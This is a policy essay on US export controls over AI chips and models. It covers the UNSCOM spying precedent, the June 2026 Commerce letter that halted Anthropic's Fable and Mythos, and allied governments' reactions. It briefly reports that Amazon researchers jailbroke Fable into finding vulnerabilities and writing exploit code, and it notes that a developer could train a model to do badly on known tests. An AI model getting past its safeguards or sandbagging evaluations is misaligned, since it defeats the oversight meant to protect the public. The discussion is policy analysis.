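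BIS issued its November 2026 rule on data centers with Chinese customers without waiting for Congress. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule continues to apply to chips after they are sold. If a data center in Brazil takes on enough Chinese customers two years later, it may need a license, even if it bought its chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. Its operator therefore has to keep checking who its customers are and who owns them. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also requires exporters to name certain remote users. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports a law that would give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

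Each of these steps addresses a real loophole in the previous control. But a list of which companies rent AI chips, and how many they rent, reveals more about business plans than a map of the chips does, and it can reveal who is working on sensitive research. Officials investigating tax, immigration or political activity could also use it. There is no public evidence that they have done so, and the broadest plan to collect this data, which covered cloud providers, had not taken effect when Biden left office.

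### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

In the 1990s the United States hid a second function in equipment that inspectors used to verify disarmament. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying their salaries, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

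Iraq hid so much that UNSCOM began to collect intelligence itself. From about 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners and recorded Iraqi security units as they moved files and equipment ahead of a search. The inspectors could not break the codes, so they passed recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States. UNSCOM's leaders had approved this operation. In 1998 the United States took over much of the listening. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had run the effort, complained that UNSCOM then received little intelligence in return.

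UNSCOM had put cameras in Iraqi factories and sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. In the second operation, American intelligence officers worked among the technicians who built and maintained this system. Without telling UNSCOM, they hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept the Iraqi military's microwave communications.

Ritter resigned in August 1998, accusing Washington of holding back inspections, and newspapers soon reported UNSCOM's cooperation with Israel. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The Post described the hidden antennas that March.

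The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. William Arkin, a military analyst, studied the list of 100 targets and counted 49 connected with the regime itself, such as palaces and security services, and only 13 connected with banned weapons or missiles. He thought information from the inspections had helped the planners. The list doesn't prove this, since the United States had other sources, but it shows why Iraqi officials would assume it.

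Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997, denied that it had spied for anyone. He and other defenders argued that Iraq's deception had left UNSCOM no choice but to accept help from intelligence agencies. The same Iraqi units guarded Saddam Hussein and hid the weapons, so anyone eavesdropping to find the weapons would also learn about Hussein's security.

This is a good defense of the scanners, which served UNSCOM's purpose even if some of what they recorded also interested Washington. It does not work for the antennas, because UNSCOM did not know they were there and so could not have used them to plan inspections. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to grant access for disarmament, and the United States used that access to listen to Iraq's army.

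### UNMOVIC's staff and money

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN employees, who are forbidden by the UN Charter to take instructions from any government. The UN paid them out of a 0.8 percent share of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, so no inspector depended on a defense ministry for a salary.

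Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, still accepted tips from intelligence agencies, since no inspection body could search a country the size of Iraq without them. But he insisted that governments should pass information to inspectors and get none back. Some former UNSCOM inspectors objected to the changes, saying that many of the best weapons experts worked for governments and would not leave to join the UN.

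Despite UNMOVIC's better staffing rules, Iraq kept it out for almost three years and agreed to admit inspectors only in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNMOVIC then carried out 731 inspections in less than four months, and Iraq usually let its teams in promptly. But in January 2003 Hussein accused the new inspectors of doing "intelligence work". They left that March, before the American-led invasion.

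### How much distrust the spying caused

Iraq was obstructing inspections years before the United States began eavesdropping with hidden antennas around 1996, so the early obstruction could not have been a reaction to the eavesdropping. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That September, Iraq held an inspection team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the team would not hand back documents on the nuclear program. Until 1995, Iraq denied having made biological weapons.

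Iraqi officials had also called inspectors spies from the start, which was convenient whether or not they believed it. They may have had better grounds for the accusation even before newspapers reported any spying. In June 1996 Iraq broke up a CIA-backed coup plot, and Ritter later alleged that some members of an inspection team had been involved. In late 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors. Whatever Iraq suspected by then, it also wanted an end to sanctions and had lost hope that cooperation would bring one.

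The revelations probably did more damage outside Iraq. Russia, France and China already wanted to ease the sanctions, and the reports gave them a strong argument against restoring UNSCOM. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had to defend the neutrality of inspections as a whole. The spying therefore helped end UNSCOM and delay its replacement, but it explains little of Iraq's behavior before 1998.

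China's complaints about Nvidia call for similar caution. A government that wants to promote its own chipmakers will find reasons to distrust American ones, however carefully Congress writes the Chip Security Act. The response of Brazil or Malaysia is a better test, because neither has much reason to invent a grievance and both want the chips. Unlike Iraq, they can also buy some of their chips from other suppliers if they lose confidence in the checks.

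UNMOVIC's rules suggest how to make location checks easier to trust. Under the June text, Commerce could collect each chip's location and user for its own record, which is more than a smuggling check needs. An independent operator could instead run the landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, tell BIS whether each chip had passed, and release the details only when one failed.

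## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic and the licensing that followed

The chip rules control hardware that companies sell, ship or rent out. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export law to people using AI models, requiring a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick lifted the requirement eighteen days later. By then the government had also begun to influence when OpenAI could release a new model, and to whom.

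### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and officials wanted to see such models before release. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials.

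The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or advance approval for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a center-left think tank, calls the June 12 letter a stark contradiction of that promise. The letter did contradict it politically, but the promise was narrower than it looked. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export controls, and the last section prevents anyone from enforcing the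 order in court.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report reached the government.

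Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, like those BIS had sent to chip companies. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut out Americans too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

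Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

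OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. On June 26, at the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "Bad news". OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch. Lutnick is not known to have sent OpenAI a letter like the one he sent Anthropic, so the company apparently complied without a legal order.

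### A rule about military intelligence

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited for the letter, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Some reports instead named the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but Lutnick did not cite it, and officials had stopped enforcing it in May 2025. The control would also have fit poorly, because it covered transfers of weights and Fable's users never receive any.

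The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* is meant to keep American goods and technology away from foreign military intelligence. It lists intelligence bodies in ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a body or serve its work. The definition of a military-intelligence user is fairly narrow and covers the intelligence and reconnaissance units of armed forces and national guards.

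Suppose a programmer in Toronto wants Fable to find errors in a billing program. The letter required a license for this, even though Canada is not one of the ten countries and the programmer does not work for a foreign army. Under another paragraph of the same rule, officials review applications with a presumption of denial, so BIS would normally have refused the license on the ground that Russian military intelligence might benefit.

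The government would answer that spies hide their identities. A Russian officer can rent a server or set up a company in Toronto, and the rule covers diversion to military-intelligence users from the ten countries wherever they are. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But that officer could also hire a front company in Delaware, which the letter would have allowed. And if the possibility that a foreigner might pass something on were enough to justify a restriction, BIS could use section 744.22 to restrict almost any product worldwide, and the list of countries would serve no purpose.

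Earlier is-informed letters usually concerned particular buyers. According to Just Security, the department had sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, naming customers in China that might be involved in weapons programs. A letter to Anthropic about users in the ten countries and customers elsewhere whom BIS had reason to suspect would have followed that practice.

### The step missing from the second ground

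Section 4817, which FindLaw reproduces, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security and has no list of countries. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress expected letters like Lutnick's.

However, the secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the president to run an interagency process with the Defense, Energy and State Departments that includes a period for public comment. The government has not publicly shown that Fable, which had been on sale for three days, had been through this process. Officials could argue that an earlier process had identified a wider category that includes the two models. They could not easily argue that "interim" controls can come before identification, because the provision applies those controls to technology already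 identified. The secretary must also consider which countries already face restrictions and who the likely users are when choosing the level of control, but Lutnick's letter treated Canada and North Korea alike.

Four House members, two from each party, raised the lack of process in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Their twelve questions included whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had tested those models against the same standard, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before acting.

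Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because the State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications but not is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). That reasonably describes letters issued under section 744.22, but it fits section 4817 poorly, because the power in that section comes from an interagency process. Kessler's defense therefore works best if the letter rests on section 744.22, the legal basis that least fits a worldwide ban.

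### Is a model's answer an export?

Both grounds apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, the content of its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to describe as controlled technology, but the programmer in Toronto never receives them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some whom the company needed to repair the safeguards.

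A more promising theory is that the models' answers are controlled "technology", which the EAR define as information required to develop, produce or use an item. A detailed explanation of how to build a controlled hacking tool might therefore count, but an explanation of why an invoice shows the wrong total would not. Lutnick's letter covered both kinds of answer, and Mayer Brown points out that it does not identify the items for which the models supposedly supplied the required information.

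Only the third theory, that access itself is an export, is broad enough to support the letter. BIS had taken a different view in three advisory opinions about cloud computing:

- In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about users' nationality.
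- In January 2011 it advised that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud company's servers does not thereby receive an export of the customers' data, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Access to other controlled technology could still require a license.
- In November 2014 it considered foreign customers who use a program on an American server instead of downloading it. There was "no export of software", it concluded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014).

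These opinions do not settle the matter, because BIS wrote them for older kinds of service. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran programs on their own data, and the provider could not see what they were doing. Fable answers questions with new text that may contain technical knowledge the customer did not have. BIS acknowledged in the 2014 opinion that there "may be export of technology in this context". A government lawyer could argue from that sentence, but the argument would again depend on what a particular answer contained. BIS also noted in 2009 that a service outside the EAR can still be unlawful if the provider knows it will directly help someone make missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS therefore already had a way to restrict dangerous services, but it depended on what the provider knew about the use.

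For foreigners inside the United States, the government also had to show a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it could, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. The article argues that if BIS does not count sharing object code as a release despite that risk, it has little reason to count a chat with Fable as one.

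Members of Congress also had doubts about how far BIS's authority extended, so the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. As of June 12, the Senate had not agreed to bring model access under export law, though doing so may be sensible.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada. It asked a judge to vacate the directive and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding what ECRA and other laws allow.

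Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress protected so that sanctions would not stop the exchange of books, films and ideas. According to Harvard Law Review, this protection limits the emergency powers law IEEPA but not the EAR. However, Section 4817 also refers to the protection and forbids the secretary to use that section against anything it covers. Legion could therefore invoke the protection under one of the two laws that Lutnick had cited, if a court agreed that an AI model counts as informational material, as a book does.

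Legion dropped the case once its access returned, so no court decided any of this. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Reagan's pipeline ban and the encryption controls also ended or changed before the courts reached a final decision.

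### How serious was the security problem?

The government's defenders describe the letter as a reluctant response to a real danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards to get a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export law only when the company refused. Asked in Congress about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

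If Sacks is right, officials wanted a product recall but had no recall law for AI models. An export control worked as a recall because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. Officials would then have reused export authority for safety, which many people would forgive if the danger was grave.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that it was not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Chinese military hacker would have gained nothing from this trick. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is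 the office Kessler named when members of Congress asked who does the government's risk assessments.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, and its tests do not address every concern. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Even if this bypass exposed only a harmless ability, others may expose dangerous ones. Officials who had just learned of the bypass could reasonably have wanted a few days to check.

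Even so, the remedy did not match that danger. An American criminal can bypass a safeguard as easily as a foreign one, but the letter, on its face, did not restrict Americans. For two weeks it also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models whose safeguards the government wanted repaired. Safety did improve somewhat in the end, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also refuses more harmless coding requests.

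### Was it punishment or leverage?

Others saw the letter as part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which had begun over the military's use of Claude. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out "forever". In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one contributor suspected that officials were not seriously frightened of the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. In August, Judge Rita Lin wrote in the supply chain case that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling concerned the Pentagon's measures, so it does not show why Lutnick acted.

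The terms on which Lutnick withdrew the controls are better evidence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, and Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access, staff to work alongside them, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

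All of these promises concern security. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have demanded that the company drop its limits on military use, but there is no public sign that this happened. The administration also restricted OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. It threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI, but a grudge against Anthropic cannot explain why it wanted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 held back.

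The case for leverage is stronger. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic got two existing models back partly by making promises about models it had not yet built, and Lutnick can enforce those promises without going to court. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and was last valued at more than $900 billion, so a second shutdown would have been very damaging. This resembles reuse of permission, although the government asked for something closely related to the danger it had described. An official could later use the same threat to demand something unrelated.

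### Oversight without a statute

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay, with protection against political favoritism. The Center for American Progress, which condemns the administration's methods, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

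On this view, the government was doing a necessary job without the law it needed. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits the June 2 order with building the "scaffolding" of a workable system, above all a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But Just Security argued in an article on the order that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order cites no statute for that purpose.

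The order offers only a voluntary review, but export law gave the government a way to pressure companies that declined it. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation argued that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer considered that forecast proven after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to confirming it before Congress in July. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path.

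This explanation fits the public evidence best, partly because it does not depend on anyone's motives. ECRA let officials act by letter whether they sincerely feared a cyberattack or wanted power over Anthropic. BIS had used the statute to decide where American products could go, but Lutnick and Kessler were now using it to influence whether an American company could sell a product at all. Because they did so through private letters and requests, Congress never voted on the change. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the July hearing, complained that letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

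### The secret framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, about when the order's 60 days ran out, and did not publish it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank argues that the restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished framework together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one.

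There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry US officials most. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. It argues that officials could still publish which kinds of ability bring a model under review, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. Without this information, a developer cannot predict whether its next model will need approval, and a court or a member of Congress cannot tell whether two similar models were treated the same.

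Critics fear that officials will use this freedom for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election, as a "trusted partner", but leaves out the Democrats. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model to help a rival in which his family has invested, or who secretly demands changes to what a model says. No public evidence shows that any of this has happened. Officials are known only to have limited two companies' models on security grounds and approved wider releases within weeks. The fears are still reasonable, because the secrecy of the process would make abuse hard for outsiders to detect.

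### The NSA as reviewer and intelligence collector

The order gives the central decision to the NSA, which has interests of its own. The agency helps protect American government systems, and it also collects intelligence by intercepting foreign communications. These jobs can conflict when it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. Telling the software's maker would help protect Americans, because the maker could then fix the flaw, but the agency would rather keep it secret if it wants to spy on a foreign ministry that uses the same software.

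Under the framework, the government can examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer's other partners receive it. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, which includes the NSA, to find unknown software flaws and coordinate repairs. If the model found 200 such flaws in an operating system during the government's examination, the NSA could learn of them first and have a say in how quickly others hear of them. The agency was in a similar position in the 1990s, when it advised on export licenses for encryption that it also hoped to break.

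No public evidence shows that the NSA has used a model review to collect flaws for spying. The order requires that the government's access be subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", which could include a ban on doing so. Because the framework is secret, outsiders do not know whether it contains such a ban.

Press reports in December 2026 raised the question of which role the agency was playing. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop research on breaking encryption, and to confine any later work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says the arrangement was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The companies had told the NSA and CAISI that they were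 advancing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Faisal reports that neither the NSA nor the two companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request as of December 4. According to VandeHei, it is unclear whether every company paused its work.

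A pause would serve the NSA's protective role if it gave banks, hospitals and governments time to adopt stronger encryption. Keeping the research within a team close to the NSA would also serve its intelligence role, since the agency would learn of weaknesses before most of the people who rely on the encryption. In December, the agency publicly warned about AI and encryption sooner than the companies had expected, then issued guidelines. This favors the protective explanation, because an agency that wanted to exploit old encryption for as long as possible would have had reason to keep quiet.

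Beyond cryptography, VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. The forum user interstice (2026), who reposted the article on LessWrong, singled this out as its most interesting point. If it is accurate, the agency has been refusing models under an order that disclaims any power to require its approval.

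## How other governments responded to the June 2026 order

The June 12 order cut off foreign governments and companies from Anthropic's newest models. Days earlier, the European Union had negotiated access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Dutch government had no advance notice of the order. Several leaders complained at a summit the following week and called for AI that the United States could not switch off, but most of the funding they could point to was part of plans made before the order.

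### Complaints and requests

On June 14, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns", as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. But he called the problem "a shared challenge" and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission therefore accepted the safety concern but objected to whom the order excluded. *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), a statement by Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the decision outright and asked for more investment in research and computing power.

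Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on the same day that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Newsday, 2026). In his view, it would be a mistake to rely on so few suppliers again.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the G7 summit of wealthy democracies from June 15 to 17. He called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger of advanced models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to another Newsday report (2026). He also appealed to American self-interest, warning that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, as quoted in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was friendlier and praised American efforts to make AI companies introduce powerful models responsibly, as Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects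 progress on broadening access*.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than to exempt Britain. The refusal upset British politicians, but it fit the stated danger, because a foreign spy can set up a front company in London as easily as in Toronto.

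Other governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Lutnick that would have let selected countries or companies use advanced American models (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). It would have satisfied the members but left everyone else worse off by comparison. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the G7 summit, called instead for "broad and inclusive" access. The question became less urgent two weeks later, when Lutnick lifted the controls worldwide.

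The Dutch government was the calmest. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, a letter to parliament of June 30, Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs, wrote that Dutch dependence was not a new issue. Aerdts rated the direct effect on competitiveness as low, because good alternatives remained and Anthropic had shut out Americans too. On June 17 members of parliament had asked whether the United States could now use access to apply geopolitical pressure. Aerdts replied on August 31 in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (2026), and admitted the dependence but did not judge American motives.

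Japan's government and some of its financial institutions had access to Mythos by June 5, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). A week after the order, Japan published a draft revision of its national AI plan. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the draft names Mythos as a cybersecurity risk and calls for Japan to evaluate such models with foreign agencies and developers. Japan was apparently responding to the model's capabilities rather than to the export order, since a week is little time to rewrite a national plan.

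The order gave Chinese developers a commercial opportunity. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable does, and the United States cannot use export controls to withdraw them. A Chinese company could repeat Macron's warning almost word for word to its own customers. It is much less certain that many customers have switched since June. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, writes that companies often prefer cheaper Chinese models to the leading American ones, but gives no figures, and price alone could explain that preference.

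### Money and law since June

The largest European plan, the Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, came out on June 3, nine days before the order. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and open-source software. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. The package also proposes new procurement rules, under which only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

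Canada launched its strategy, AI for All, on June 4. It is worth $2.3 billion and includes a national supercomputer, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada dated June 8, promised AI governed "on our own terms". Both came before the order, so the order cannot have caused the strategy, but Carney could cite it as proof that he had been right.

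Macron promised more money for French AI in direct response to the order, though the Newsday report gives no sum. France's domestic intelligence agency also announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart changed suppliers too. The German Marshall Fund treats these decisions as part of the same movement. But the order did not affect Palantir's products, and intelligence agencies rarely choose a new data system in a few days, so older worries about American suppliers are a likelier explanation.

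In the Netherlands, members of parliament asked the government to change a spending decision because of the order. The EU had planned a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centers. In a March letter, the Dutch government had said that its budget had no room for the contribution needed to compete for one. The members argued that the loss of Fable was exactly the kind of disruption the government had warned of in that letter. On August 31, Aerdts replied that the government still wanted the market to pay for gigafactories in full.

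In June, the Dutch government declined to call for an emergency European summit. It later told the Commission that it might join a Franco-German project to build frontier models, and it agreed to study whether a planned innovation agency could support European chips. It committed no new money to either.

The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI is more likely to be a consequence of the order. According to the German Marshall Fund, the plan aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate advanced models and to create structured ways to get secure access to them. The EU had been asking for access to Mythos since the spring, so it might have wanted such a plan anyway, but losing access days after obtaining it must have strengthened the case.

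European governments also moved closer to Washington. While Fable was still unavailable, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that EU officials were planning a regular dialogue with the United States on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". The public record fits that description fairly well, although governments have so far built little that they had not already planned.

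### Would European data centers or models help?

Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, thinks the sudden loss of access could be good for Europe, because a gradual loss might never have seemed urgent. The harm was also fairly limited, since most European businesses could use another model in the meantime and public services did not yet rely heavily on the leading American ones. Shamir also correctly predicted that Washington would soon restore access, partly because Anthropic needed its foreign employees.

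He advises giving American companies a reason to need Europe. Computing power is so scarce that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI. If Anthropic ran its models in European data centers and earned a large share of its revenue there, a cutoff would cost the company far more, and Washington might hesitate to order one.

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, is more doubtful. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, it accepts that hosting servers in France could help in negotiations but says this would not prevent a cutoff. The June order supports the Council on this point, because Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic as an American company, wherever its servers were. The Council wants Europe to develop its own frontier models, reserve computing power for European developers and give European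 suppliers preference in public contracts.

That would be expensive. Shamir notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's entire defense budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford quoted by Nolan, would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models. She questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost of a race.

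Downloading an open model is a cheaper way to escape an American cutoff. The Dutch government notes that open models are coming close to the most advanced ones. But a safety regulator cannot recall a downloaded model either. If the June order pushes foreign hospitals and companies toward open models, the next order will reach fewer of them, even if it responds to a serious danger.

### The comparison with Snowden

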